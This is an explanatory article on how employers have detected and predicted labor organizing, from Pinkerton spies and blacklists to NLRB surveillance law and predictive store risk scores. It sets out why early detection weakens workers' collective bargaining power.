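# AI detection of collective action and its effect on bargaining power

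## What is collective action, and where does its bargaining power come from?

Collective action is people acting together for a shared aim that none of them could reach alone. Examples include strikes, protest marches and campaigns to bring a union into a workplace. Organizing is the work of getting people to act together, from the first private conversations to a public demand. Employers and governments have long had reasons to detect organizing early, and some employers now use software to estimate where it is likely to begin. The value of this early knowledge to them depends on what people gain by acting together.

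A union is an organization of workers that negotiates as a group with an employer over pay, hours and conditions. A strike is a joint refusal to work until the terms improve. Both depend on bargaining power, the ability to obtain better terms because refusing to cooperate would harm the other side.

### The arithmetic of a strike

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who do similar jobs. If one leaves, the other 99 cover most of the work and the firm loses $10 a day. If all 100 stop working, nobody is left to cover, and the firm loses $4,000 a day. A worker who asks for a raise alone therefore has little bargaining power, because the firm has no reason to raise her pay by more than the $10 a day it would lose without her. If all 100 bargain together, the firm has reason to pay up to $4,000 a day in raises, or $40 each, which is four times the most that a worker could get alone.

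If the 100 workers bargained separately, they could get at most 100 × 10, or 1,000 a day in total. They could win the remaining 3,000 only if they could stop work together. This is because the workers can fill in for one another, so each additional absence costs the firm more than the one before. If only one technician could keep the machines running, that technician could cost the firm the full 4,000 by leaving, and acting together would add little.

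Forty a head is the upper limit, and a settlement will usually fall below it because strikers lose their wages while they are out and the firm may have stock to sell or replacements to hire. But the workers may not need to strike, since a firm that expects to lose 4,000 a day may well pay to avoid the loss. Their bargaining power therefore depends heavily on whether the employer believes they would really walk out together.

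### Union membership in the United States

Most American workers bargain alone. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0 percent of US wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, or 14.7 million people. In 1983, the first year with comparable figures, the rate was 20.1 percent. The average hides a wide split: 32.9 percent of public-sector workers were members, against 5.9 percent in the private sector, and in restaurants and bars the rate was only 1.8 percent. (A government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data for October 2025, so the annual figures rest on eleven months.)

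Among full-time workers, union members had median earnings of $1,404 a week and nonunion workers $1,174. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not adjust this comparison for occupation, industry, age, firm size or region, all of which differ between the two groups, so the $230 difference cannot be read as the effect of bargaining power.

Low membership is also a poor guide to what workers want. *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for a privacy group and a workers' rights group, cites research in which nearly half of US workers say they would join a union if they had the chance. Employer opposition explains some of the gap between that figure and 10 percent, but another obstacle would remain even if no employer resisted.

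### The free-rider problem

Suppose the 100 workers could win a raise of 20 a day each by striking, and everyone would get it, including those who kept working. If one more worker joining the strike increases the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, her participation is worth 20 a day to the group but only 0.20 a day to her. She alone bears her lost wages and her risk of dismissal. If her expected losses from these are more than 0.20 a day, she is better off staying at work and hoping the others strike. If all 100 workers reason this way, there is no strike and they don't get the raise.

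The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He wrote that rational, self-interested people "will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless the group is quite small, or unless coercion or "some other special device" makes them. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this argument, which soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", challenged a cherished assumption of democratic thought that groups would tend to act whenever their members stood to benefit jointly.

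Taken literally, the thesis is too strong, since unions and strikes exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025) lists, as a question for political science, why people sometimes keep producing shared benefits when the incentives favor free riding. Olson's exception for small groups is part of the answer. In a crew of four, one person's joining might raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which would make joining worth 5 a day to her instead of 0.20. Members of a small crew also notice who is holding back. And many people will join, but only once enough others have. The number they wait for is their participation threshold.

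Free riding shows up in official survey figures. In 2025, 1.8 million Americans held jobs covered by a union contract but reported no union affiliation. The survey does not establish why each of them stayed out, and some may have had reasons other than saving the dues.

Organizers therefore have good reason to start with a few people who know and trust one another, and to add the rest one conversation at a time. They also have reason to do this in private, because the employer can act against a small group far more easily than a large one.

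### A union drive, step by step

Most private-sector workers in the United States who want a union go through the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. The board also enforces the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects joint action over pay and conditions whether or not a union is involved. A union drive in the firm of 100 would go roughly as follows.

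Organizing a union begins with workers talking to each other. In *The Five Basic Steps to Organizing a Union*, the United Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers of America (UE) suggests that workers quietly approach a few colleagues who seem likely to be interested. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) gives similar advice in *How to Organize*, and says workers should discuss the union only on breaks, away from work areas or off company property, "to avoid tipping off management as long as possible". The CWA warns that organizing will be much harder if the employer finds out while workers are still identifying their grievances. At this stage, perhaps four or five of the 100 workers know about the effort.

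Those few then build an organizing committee. The CWA wants it to include at least a tenth of the workforce, which is ten people here, and UE wants it to include people from every major department and every shift. Committee members talk to their colleagues individually, find out who supports a union, and try to persuade the undecided. This can take a long time. The American Association of University Professors' guide to forming a new union describes a lengthy round of office visits before a campaign goes public. Organizers often delay going public until they are confident of a majority.

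Workers then sign authorization cards, which state that the union may represent them. If 30% of the workers sign, they can ask the NLRB for an election, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the procedure. Organizers usually try for many more. If a majority signs, the workers can also ask the employer to recognize the union without a vote. If the employer refuses, the workers can petition for an election. *Basic Steps to Forming a Union* (2024), a federal guide from the WORK Center, lists a strike for recognition as another possible option.

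The petition makes the drive official. According to the NLRB's *Conduct Elections*, agency staff check that at least 30 percent of the employees support the petition, and the employer must post a notice about it where workers will see it. The two sides then try to agree on an election date and on who may vote. If they cannot, the agency's regional director holds a hearing and may order an election.

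A majority of the votes cast decides the election. If 80 of the 100 workers vote, the union needs 41 votes to win. That rule is long-standing, but Law360's *New NLRB Challenge May Make Elections Tougher For Unions* (October 2026) reports a new legal challenge to the precedent behind it. If a union needed a majority of all eligible workers, it would need 51 votes, and not voting would have the same effect as voting against the union.

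If the union wins, the NLRB certifies it and the employer must bargain with it in good faith over a first contract, but the employer may lawfully keep rejecting terms it dislikes. New York City's guide *Forming a Union* cautions workers that real improvements usually take much more than a bare majority. That is because the vote obliges the employer to negotiate, but how much it concedes still depends on what it would lose if the workers stopped, and 41 people out of 100 may not be able to stop much of the work.

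### When the employer finds out

An employer learns of a drive that goes to an election by the time the notice is posted, and most find out well before that. The CWA expects the typical employer to start campaigning against the union once the committee begins talking openly with co-workers, or sooner if somebody tips the employer off. In the firm of 100, that would be after the ten-person committee has formed but before it has collected most of the cards.

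The U.S. Supreme Court and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) have also said that employers usually learn of organizing campaigns early. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), the Court found that in four of the five campaigns it considered, the employer had known of the drive "almost at the outset". In the fifth, the union asked for recognition about a week after the card-signing began, but the employer still gave a speech before the union had a majority. The Court added that unions normally tell the employer early on purpose, because to prove later that a manager punished people for organizing, a union has to show that the manager knew about it. The NLRB's *Representation Case Procedures* (2023) draws on the same ruling, states that organizing campaigns "rarely catch employers by surprise", and uses this to defend a shorter wait between petition and vote.

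However, the Court saw only cases in which employers were accused of illegal conduct against a union drive, which excluded any employer who never noticed a drive. *The Empirical Case for Streamlining the NLRB Certification Process* (Bronfenbrenner and Warren, 2011) offers broader evidence from a random sample of 1,000 union elections held between 1999 and 2003. For the 2003 elections, Bronfenbrenner and Warren used the case files to date each alleged employer violation. Of the serious allegations, such as threats, surveillance or dismissal for union activity, 47 percent concerned events before the petition, and about a tenth concerned events at least 150 days before it. The share was the same among allegations that ended in a ruling or settlement for the union, so weak or invented charges are unlikely to account for it.

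In one case, according to the official complaint, Hillside Acres, an employer in Willard, Ohio, gave a union activist a written warning on December 6, 2002, disciplined the activist again three days later, ordered a suspension the next day and dismissed the activist a week after that. The union did not file its petition until February 6. It still won the vote on April 21, so the employer's early knowledge did not prevent a union victory.

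These figures are more than twenty years old, and they count allegations, so they do not show what share of employers knew early. They also come from a sample of elections, which includes only drives that survived long enough to reach one. The sample therefore leaves out the drives that early knowledge damaged most, those that died after an employer learned of the talks among the first four or five people.

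### Detection and prediction

In all of these cases the employer detected organizing, meaning it found out that organizing was already under way or who was taking part. A supervisor who overhears a conversation about union cards has detected a drive, and so has a company that finds its workers' posts about a union on social media. Prediction is an estimate of how likely organizing is before it is visible, and possibly before anyone has thought of it. An employer that thinks it has detected organizing can be wrong about the facts, but a prediction has no such facts to check against when it is made, and even when an estimate of a 10 percent chance is sound, no organizing will follow in most cases.

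An estimate of how likely workers are to organize can describe a site or a person. Frerick and colleagues discuss press reports that Whole Foods, the grocery chain that Amazon owns, kept a heat map of its stores that used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover and distance to a union office, to estimate how likely each store was to see a union campaign. That is a risk score for a site and names nobody, whereas a risk score for a person would rank individual employees by how likely they are to organize. Head office can use a site score to decide where to send consultants, retrain managers or raise pay, while a manager can use personal scores to decide whom to transfer, watch or not hire. A site score can still help a manager single out individuals, since a manager who sees a high score for a store with twenty employees knows where to start looking for names.

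Early detection matters because acting against a drive costs more as the drive grows. In the firm of 100, losing the first five organizers would cost the employer about 50 a day, while a strike by everyone would cost 4,000. An employer who hears of the drive after 60 people have signed cards has no such cheap option. An employer who knows early also doesn't have to punish anyone. It might instead raise everyone's pay by 5 a day, at a cost of 500 a day, and remove the grievance before the workers have combined. The workers would be better off, but with much less than they might have won together, and they would have no means to defend the raise if the employer later took it back.

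Employers who usually learn of an organizing drive in its first weeks may gain little from learning a few days sooner. Prediction could alert them much earlier, before workers have formed a committee, signed union cards or even discussed organizing. What changes if employers know that early?

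## How did employers detect organizing before computers?

By the early 1890s, American employers could hire detectives to find out whether their workers were organizing. Pinkerton's National Detective Agency advertised this service to companies "desirous of ascertaining whether their employees are joining any secret labor organizations". The postal workers' union APWU (2006) reprints the advertisement.

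### The operative and the daily report

*The Pinkerton Labor Spy* (Friedman, 1907), by a former Pinkerton stenographer, gives the fullest account of the method. Friedman wrote it for a socialist publisher to expose the agency, and some of his claims about the agency's influence cannot be checked. But the routine he described closely matches the sworn testimony that spies and their clients gave to the US Senate thirty years later.

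If a mine owner asked the agency for help, it would advertise for several experienced coal miners, since an advertisement for just one might look odd. An official would interview the men who answered and sound out a likely one. Friedman says that often four in five refused. The man who accepted became a "secret operative". He rented a room to himself, applied for a job at the mine, and spent his evenings buying drinks for the other miners and learning what they thought of the management. Every day he wrote a report by hand, signed it with a number, and mailed it to a post office box that the agency had rented under a false name. Clerks typed it up for the client, who normally knew the operative only by his number.

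If the mine had no union, the operative looked for people who wanted one. He reported them as "Dangerous Union Agitators", and the client dismissed them within days on some pretext. The agency sent the client a weekly summary, with advice on how to dismiss them without drawing suspicion to the operative. If there was already a union, he joined it and reported on its meetings and members, and the client began replacing the members with non-union men. During a strike, he told the client how strong the strikers were and what they planned next. Friedman thought employers won nine strikes in ten because of this information. Nobody could verify that number, but it is easy to see why an employer would pay for the information. A firm losing 4,000 a day has good reason to settle, unless it learns that the strikers will run out of money by Friday.

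Friedman also thought it was easy to stop a union from forming but hard to destroy one that had gained a foothold, which fits the arithmetic of the firm of 100.

The operative earned $18 a week plus expenses, and the client paid at least $10 for each daily report. Mine owners in Telluride, Colorado, paid $7,000 over two years, close to that rate, for a Pinkerton operative named George Riddell. The agency had told him to uncover a criminal "Inner Circle" in the miners' union, but he found no trace of one.

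### What the spies of Seattle passed on

Few of these reports survive, because agencies and clients hid or destroyed most of them. Seattle is an exception. The city's largest employers founded Associated Industries of Seattle in March 1919, a month after a general strike, and the group ran at least six spies. In *Manufacturing a Menace*, Cuffin reconstructs the spies' work from hundreds of reports in the private papers of two businessmen.

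Edward Graham, or Agent #17, was a shipyard foreman. He belonged to the Boilermakers' union and to the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical union that hoped to unite all workers in one organization. In September 1919 the IWW's members elected him chairman of the regional committee that defended their jailed comrades. Less than two months later he helped police raid the union's headquarters, where they arrested a leading organizer and seized lists of every member in the Seattle area. A month after that he was still auditing the union's books and passing on what he found.

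His reports went to Broussais Beck, the manager of the Bon Marche department store, who forwarded information to the association's secretary and, through him, to its board. One of Graham's lists gave the name, job, location and other union membership of IWW delegates and organizers, nearly all the information an employer needed to dismiss them. Agent #106, who reported almost daily for about a year, had access to the Boilermakers' financial statements. Two other agents warned that the city's labor council would concentrate its campaign on the Bon Marche. Agent #172 sat in on meetings of two carpenters' locals (union branches covering one town or workplace) and estimated that both would collapse in five or six months if the employers kept up the pressure.

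Associated Industries therefore knew who the organizers were, what they planned and roughly how long they could last. Knowing how long they could last may have mattered most for the carpenters, because an employer has little reason to offer anything to a local it expects to fold within months.

### Company police and blacklists

Some employers did their own surveillance. A clerk in a small Seattle clothing store told Agent #106 that his shop had a union but the Bon Marche did not because its store detectives were so quick to spot union activists. Department stores had first hired such detectives to check on honesty and service.

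The best-known company force was Ford's Service Department, run by Harry Bennett. A cartoon caption in UE News, the newspaper of the United Electrical Workers, described it as a widespread spy system for finding and firing union supporters. The paper was partisan, but Ford did little to hide its hostility to unions. In May 1937, Bennett's men beat up union organizers in front of newspaper photographers outside the company's plant in Dearborn, Michigan. A company force like this needed false identities less than an agency did, and it could act immediately on what it saw.

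A fired organizer could find work with another employer, so employers also shared names. Railroads kept blacklists from at least the 1870s. Historians have paid them little attention. According to *1886 Southwest Railroad Strike, J. West Goodwin's Law and Order League*, an article on the blacklisting of the strike leader Martin Irons, the two major books on American strikebreaking say little or nothing about the practice. Not all the lists were mainly about unions. A surviving list from the Southern Pacific includes union and strike activity, but drinking is by far the most common entry, according to the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*.

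In Britain, a blacklist kept on paper cards lasted until 2009. On February 23 of that year, investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, raided a small office in Droitwich, in the English Midlands, where Ian Kerr ran the Consulting Association for large construction companies. They seized a card index with the names of 3,213 people. The cards recorded details such as union activity, past disputes and remarks from site managers. More than 40 firms had used the service, including Balfour Beatty, Skanska and Sir Robert McAlpine. Firms sent Kerr the names of people they were thinking of hiring, and he told them what was on any cards he found. They paid £3,000 a year and £2.20 for each check.

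A firm that checked 1,000 applicants in a year would therefore have paid £5,200, or £5.20 a head. That was far cheaper than keeping a spy on every building site, because somebody else had already done the detecting. A complaint by one site manager could keep a worker from being hired at forty companies, most of which had never had any contact with him.

Employers also used blacklists to make crude predictions. An employer who rejected a man because of an old blacklist card was guessing that he would organize again, and may well have been wrong.

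### What the La Follette Committee could count

Most of what historians know about the scale of American labor spying comes from a US Senate subcommittee led by Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin. It began in 1936, just after Congress gave workers a legal right to organize, and sat until 1941. According to Time, La Follette and his colleague Elbert Thomas spent four years and $200,000 on the inquiry.

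The senators could demand documents and question spies and clients under oath. Most agencies tried to destroy their records before the subpoenas arrived. Investigators searched the trash at one of them, the Railway Audit and Inspection Company, and pieced together torn letters and reports, which appear in a press photograph titled *Evidence--From the Wastebasket*. Some people connected with the company resisted in court. *United States v. Groves (1937)* concerned a government request to send them to Washington for trial, after the committee had demanded the firm's minute book, contracts, reports and accounts.

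The Spectator (1937), a British weekly that followed the hearings, reported that General Motors officials had testified to paying detective agencies $994,855.68 between January 1934 and July 1936, including $419,850.10 to Pinkerton. (Other accounts put the company's total at $839,764.) Pinkerton handed over a list of 132 employees who belonged to unions. Of these, 47 held union office, including nine recording secretaries. Across all the agencies, the committee counted 3,871 labor spies at work between 1933 and 1937.

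Other figures from the period are much larger but rest on weaker evidence. The Spectator also gives the committee's estimate that American employers spent at least $80 million a year on spies, a figure that National Labor Relations Board officials had offered in testimony. Divided among the 3,871 spies in the census, $80 million would be more than $20,000 each per year. At Friedman's price of $10 a day, a spy who reported every day would have cost $3,650 a year, and $80 million would have paid for about 22,000 of them.

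Industrial Worker, the IWW's paper, repeats an even higher estimate, that the three biggest agencies had 135,000 spies, 10,000 local branches and a combined income of $65 million in 1920. That is about $480 of income per spy, but Pinkerton was already paying each operative over $900 a year in 1907. The number of branches is as hard to believe, since Friedman lists only twenty Pinkerton offices. The estimate could only be close if nearly all of the 135,000 were occasional informants paid a few dollars for a tip.

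The committee's national count of 3,871 spies is probably too low, though, because it could include only those whose records survived. *Spying on Workers* (Dunn, 1930), a pamphlet written from the union side, describes a list of 230 "investigators" that a former employee took when he left a New Jersey utility. If one company had used that many over the years, the committee's total seems small. The true number may have been several times higher, but there is no good evidence that it reached 100,000.

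The hearings also revealed a practice similar to scoring sites for strike risk. Chrysler and General Motors officials admitted ordering spying at other companies' plants to make sure strikes would not interrupt their supply of parts. Chrysler's head of purchasing said he often got such a report before buying from a new supplier, without telling the supplier. He wanted to know whether trouble was likely there, and had less use for the names of individual workers.

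### What did the spying achieve?

The committee concluded that spies put the employer "in the very heart of the union council" from the start of any organizing effort, and that management knew no more efficient way to keep unions from forming. Its evidence included locals that collapsed. In Flint, Michigan, the General Motors town, The Spectator reports that an auto workers' local fell from 26,000 members in 1935 to 122 in 1936, and attributes the drop to union officials secretly paid by the agencies. In Hartford, Connecticut, a local of typewriter workers had 2,500 paid-up members when a spy arrived in 1934 and 75 less than a year later, after he had become its secretary.

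It is unclear from these cases how much of the damage the spies caused. Many auto workers left their locals in those years because they were disappointed with the American Federation of Labor, the national body that had organized them, and some would have left without the spies. The committee was also looking for abuses, and a wrecked local was stronger evidence of abuse than one where a spy had little effect. Some locals did survive spying. At the car maker Graham-Paige, the recording secretary of the auto workers' local spied on it for about three years, but the local was still electing officers in 1937.

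A fair test would follow many similar union locals, some with spies and some without, and compare how many survived. Historians do not appear to have done this for infiltration or for blacklists, and it may be impossible now because records were destroyed. *The Spread of Anti-Union Business Coordination (2018)* is the nearest quantitative work. It uses local data from the years between the world wars to explain why employers joined together against unions, but does not explain how long the unions lasted.

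Spying did not stop unions from growing nationally. According to American Heritage's *What Happened to Organized Labor*, union membership quadrupled between 1935 and 1945, to more than ten million. Lichtenstein's *Defending the No-Strike Pledge* gives higher counts, about 9 million at the start of the Second World War and 15 million by the end, but both sources show fast growth in the years when the committee was finding spies throughout industry. Even in Flint, auto workers occupied General Motors plants within a year of the local's collapse, and in February 1937 the company agreed to recognize their union. Ford held out longer but signed a contract in 1941.

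Something similar had happened a little earlier in San Francisco. The committee's 1942 report, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *Congress Investigates the 1934 San Francisco Strike*, found that the 1934 waterfront strike weakened the main employers' association's control over the city's labor relations, even though the association had never stopped its anti-union work.

The new labor law, a recovering economy and then the war all helped unions grow, so spying may still have held them back. Spies were probably most useful to employers while organizers were few, and much less useful once thousands of workers were ready to strike together.

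### The limits of human spies

Spies were expensive. General Motors' spending came to about $32,000 a month, enough for roughly a hundred operatives at Friedman's price, in a company with well over 100,000 workers. One spy for every thousand workers could not hear much, so agencies wanted their people to become union secretaries, who could report on the whole membership without meeting most of it. But this worked only once a union had a list of members. When four or five workers talked in somebody's kitchen, a spy learned of it only if he was one of them or one of them told him.

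The reports were also often wrong, partly because the agencies had nothing to gain from reporting that all was quiet. In a second article, The Spectator (1937) quotes detectives who testified that agency managers edited reports before the client saw them. When a client complained of getting too little, one manager told his spies to "use your imagination a little". Some agencies even created the trouble they were paid to detect. One agency offered Carl Holderman, a hosiery workers' union official, $150 a month to spy on his union and to press for higher wages and shorter hours at the Gotham Hosiery Company. Meanwhile, the agency was warning Gotham's managers of trouble at their mills and offering to deal with it.

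The Seattle reports have the same fault. Graham claimed that the IWW's shipyard local had grown by 4,800 members in six months to about 9,000, which Cuffin considers far too many for a union that was by then mostly occupied with defending its imprisoned members. Agent #181 described the labor council as short of money and torn by infighting, but also as about to seize the city. Agent #106, whom Cuffin finds much more reliable, thought radicalism was losing support. Associated Industries could tolerate the exaggerations and even used them to frighten the public. They were more of a problem for an employer who wanted to know whether to expect a strike, because he usually had no other source to check his spy against.

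Recruiting spies was risky because a worker could take the offer straight to his union, as Holderman did. Agencies therefore often "hooked" workers by hiding the purpose of the job. They looked for a married man who was short of money and paid him for reports that they said were for bankers, bondholders or an insurance company. By the time he understood what the reports were for, the agency had his receipts and his handwriting. One former agency officer testified that more than 200 of the about 300 operatives in his records had started this way. The Graham-Paige secretary, Roy Williams, was one of them. He had worked at the company for 17 years and was, according to a union colleague, the most popular man in the plant, but he had no job after he was exposed.

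A spy was useless to the agency once other workers knew who he was. The Hartford secretary lasted until December 1935. When the American Federation of Labor sent its locals a questionnaire about spies, he answered "no knowledge" to more than half of it, and a week later the union paper printed his photograph. George Riddell, who had become president of a miners' union in Utah after Telluride, had to resign when Friedman's book came out.

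The hearings of the 1930s had the same effect on the whole labor-spying trade. In April 1937, while the committee was still taking testimony, Pinkerton's board resolved to give up labor spying. Robert Pinkerton, who ran the agency, later told the *New York Times* that the firm was delighted to be out of it, but that the work had been legal at the time.

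## How did the law respond to labor spying and blacklists?

Before 1935, federal law did little to stop American employers from paying people to spy on unions. Congress had passed two related laws, but neither dealt with the spying itself.

The first response was the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which Congress passed as part of a spending law in March 1893, after a gun battle the previous July between Pinkerton guards and striking steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania. The act, now a single sentence in the U.S. Code (2010), bars the federal government and the District of Columbia from employing anyone who works for Pinkerton "or similar organization". It did not restrict private companies, so General Motors did not violate it by paying Pinkerton for spies forty years later.

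According to Teaching American History's *The Norris-La Guardia Act*, the 1932 act stopped judges from using injunctions (court orders) to break strikes and from enforcing "yellow-dog contracts", in which workers promised not to join a union as a condition of being hired. Those contracts had made spying more useful, because a spy who listed a union's members was also listing workers who had broken their contracts. The act's policy statement, in the U.S. Code (2018), declares that workers should be free from "interference, restraint, or coercion" by employers when they organize. But the act limited only what courts could do, so employers could still fire a worker whom a spy had exposed, and she had nobody to complain to.

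### The National Labor Relations Act

Three years later Congress put nearly the same words into the National Labor Relations Act and created the National Labor Relations Board to enforce them. Section 7 gives employees the right to form and join unions, to bargain collectively, and to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. Section 8(a)(1) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use these rights. Section 8(a)(3) forbids employers to discourage union membership by discriminating in hiring or firing, which makes it illegal to act on a blacklist. The act does not cover farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors or most supervisors.

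The Board looks into a possible violation only after a worker or a union files a charge. The agency's general counsel then decides whether to bring a case. An administrative law judge hears the case, the Board reviews the decision, and a federal appeals court can enforce or overturn the result. An applicant who never learns that she was on a blacklist has no reason to file a charge.

The Board derived the ban on spying from the word "interfere" in Section 8(a)(1), which does not mention spies. It reasoned that workers who think their employer is watching will be afraid to organize. The Ninth Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted with approval a version of the ban under which watching union activity becomes illegal when it "goes beyond casual and becomes unduly intrusive".

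Employers can also break the law by creating the impression of surveillance. Under the Board's test, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer does this if its words or conduct would lead reasonable employees to assume that it was watching their union activities. If a supervisor tells a worker after a private union meeting, "I hear you had a good turnout on Tuesday," the remark may be illegal even if the supervisor was only guessing, because the worker will conclude that somebody is reporting on her.

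### When is watching out of the ordinary?

Managers and workers share a building, so managers will see some organizing without trying to. The National Labor Relations Board therefore lets managers observe workers' open union activity, as long as they do nothing "out of the ordinary". The Board's *Aladdin Gaming, LLC* (2005) lists three factors to consider: how long the employer watched, how close it was to the workers, and whether it did anything else coercive at the time.

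Aladdin ran a casino hotel in Las Vegas. In June 2003 two off-duty employees were asking colleagues to sign union cards in the staff dining room, where managers also ate. A vice president stood by their table for about two minutes, then interrupted and gave the company's view of unions for eight minutes. The Board found this lawful because managers normally used the room and the workers were organizing openly. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a hotel had posted guards with binoculars in a nearby room. Aladdin had broken the law in many other ways during the same union drive, including firing two union supporters, but the majority considered only what the managers did at the tables.

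Wilma Liebman, the dissenting member, quoted a 1949 Board decision under which workers' rights include freedom from "employer intermeddling, intrusion, or even knowledge". By that standard, nearly any deliberate effort by an employer to find out about organizing is suspect. The courts have moved toward a narrower view, under which an employer may learn a great deal about organizing as long as it does not frighten workers.

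### The managers on duty

*NCRNC, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2024) shows how the test works in practice. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case. Its rulings matter more than most in labor law because any employer that loses before the Board may appeal to it.

A union began organizing at the Northeast Center, a rehabilitation facility for people with brain injuries, in June 2019. Management found out and hired a consultant to "get ahead of the union talk". In October, when the union petitioned for an election, the center started a "Manager on Duty" program, in which managers took turns walking the floors, supposedly to help the staff. Tara Golden, one of the managers, testified that their actual instructions were to note whether employees gathered in groups and to look for "suspicious activities". When she objected, her superiors told her the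 center was trying to find out who was for the union, and then fired her.

The court first compared the managers' conduct with what they had done before the drive. They turned up on unusual shifts and in unusual places only during the drive, and a nurse testified that they just stood by the time clock or walked around talking to people. On the three factors, the managers watched for long periods and stood close to the staff, and the center had also threatened and questioned one union supporter and dismissed two. The judge did not believe any innocent explanation from the center. It argued that a health care employer can always ask managers to work odd hours, but the court replied that this did not explain why it had done so here. The program was illegal, and so was firing Golden, although as a manager she had no right to join the drive herself.

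The managers had also handed out a daily flyer about labor law. Each afternoon they met to report who had asked questions, who had avoided eye contact and who had crumpled the flyer. The Board counted this as part of the illegal surveillance because it led workers to reveal clues about their views, but the court disagreed. Section 8(c), which Congress added in 1947, protects an employer's right to argue against a union without threats or promises, and the managers had seen only what anyone sees in a conversation. The court wrote that employers may investigate what workers think of a union if they use "non-coercive means". An employer could legally build a fairly good list of the union's supporters from a few weeks of such notes.

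### Monitoring that begins before a drive

The test compares an employer's conduct with its own habits, so an employer that starts watching workers before they start organizing is usually safe. *Aladdin Gaming* discusses two older cases that differ mainly in this respect. In one, the Board found nothing wrong when managers saw union activity in the parking lot, where they had long gone at the end of the day to say goodbye to the workers. In the other, the Board found it illegal for a foreman who had always taken his coffee at the foremen's table to begin sitting with the workers once organizing started.

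Suppose the firm of 100 puts a camera in its break room in January and posts a notice about it. In June, five workers begin meeting there to discuss a union, and the footage shows who they are. The firm has done nothing out of the ordinary, but it would have had to explain its reasons if it had installed the same camera in July.

A standing policy can count heavily in an employer's favor, as a recent dispute over cameras in delivery trucks shows. Stern Produce, a food distributor, had a manual telling drivers to keep the cameras on at all times. When a supervisor noticed that a known union supporter had covered his, he texted him to uncover it. According to Workplace Privacy Report's *Enforcing Policy to Keep Vehicle Dashcam On at All Times* (2024), the Board considered this out of the ordinary because the supervisor had previously checked cameras only over safety concerns. The D.C. Circuit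 overturned the Board's decision against Stern, relying heavily on the written policy. *DC Circuit Rejects NLRB Surveillance Decision*, from Littler, a law firm that represents employers, adds that the administrative law judge had also sided with the company. Stern had installed the cameras after an earlier union drive, so the ruling does not settle what happens when monitoring comes before any organizing, though its reasoning would apply at least as well there.

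Surveillance that began before an organizing drive can still be illegal. An employer that searches old footage for organizers once a drive begins has changed its practice, and one that installed the camera to catch organizers had an illegal purpose from the beginning. Firing the five workers for organizing would be illegal however the firm had identified them. But an employer's motive is hard to prove, because few employers will state it openly as Northeast's managers did.

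The D.C. Circuit's wording also fits secret monitoring badly, because it defines illegal surveillance as conduct so unusual that it creates an impression of surveillance. Taken literally, that would allow spying that nobody notices, though the Board has long treated such spying as illegal.

### Remedies and delay

When an employer loses, the Board can order it to stop, rehire anyone it fired illegally, give them back pay, and post a notice telling employees about the violation. The Board cannot impose fines, so an employer that only watched its workers may owe nothing if nobody lost wages. In one case, the Board found that the Bellagio casino had committed several violations, including surveillance of a suspended employee, and ordered it to stop, post a notice, and promise not to repeat them. The D.C. Circuit (2017) later threw out the surveillance finding.

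Back pay is usually small because the Board subtracts what the worker earned elsewhere. Suppose the firm of 100 workers fires an organizer who earned $1,000 a week. She is out of work for 10 weeks, then finds a job at $900 a week, and wins her case two years after the dismissal. She has lost $1,000 a week for 10 weeks and $100 a week for the other 94, or $19,400 before interest. If the dismissal ended an organizing drive that would have won everyone a raise of $20 a day, the firm saves $2,000 a day, enough to cover her back pay in ten working days.

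Cases often take much longer than two years. The union at Northeast petitioned for its election in October 2019. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in December 2022, and the court enforced most of the ruling in March 2024. In *CEMEX Construction Materials*, another Board case, cement truck drivers voted against a union in March 2019 by 179 to 166, so seven changed votes would have reversed the result. The Board decided in August 2023 that the company's illegal conduct had tainted the vote, and ordered it to bargain. A bargaining order is a much stronger remedy than a notice, but this one came more than four years after the vote.

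By then many of the people who took part have left. If a quarter of the workers leave each year, about 32 of an original 100 remain after four years, so a reinstated organizer returns to a workplace where most coworkers are new. The Board can ask a federal court to order temporary reinstatement while a case continues, but it seldom does, and in 2024 the Supreme Court made such orders harder to get.

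### Reporting by anti-union consultants

In 1959 Congress required disclosure through the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act. Employers and the consultants they hire to persuade workers about unions must report their agreements to the Department of Labor, which publishes them. Employers must also report money they spend to learn about the activities of employees or a union "in connection with a labor dispute", according to the department's guide to its reporting forms. An employer may therefore still buy such information if it reports the spending, and an employer that buys it before there is any dispute can argue that it has nothing to report.

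Consultants must report an agreement within 30 days of making it, but employers have until 90 days after their fiscal year ends. If an employer whose fiscal year ends in December hires a consultant in January, it can wait until the end of March the following year to report it, usually long after the union vote.

There is also an exemption for "advice". Consultants who speak to workers have to report, but those who only write speeches and scripts for supervisors generally do not, provided the employer is free to reject the material. The department tried to narrow this exemption in 2016, but a federal court blocked the change. Funk (2025), in *Written Testimony of Bob Funk*, told Congress that department analysts had estimated in 2011 that consultants reported only 7.4 percent of their work. Funk runs LaborLab, a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement.

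Even the consultants and employers who plainly have to report often do not. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OLMS Can Do More to Protect Workers' Rights to Unionize* (2024) found that only 428 employers reported hiring persuaders or similar activity between January 2021 and August 2023. Research suggests that employers hired consultants in about 825 of the roughly 1,100 organizing campaigns in 2021 alone. Employers filed 49 percent of their reports late, and consultants filed 83 percent of theirs late. The office that enforces the law cannot fine late filers. It can sue for a missing report, and willful failure to file is a crime, but officials told the auditors that they had not pursued prosecutions because willfulness is hard to prove.

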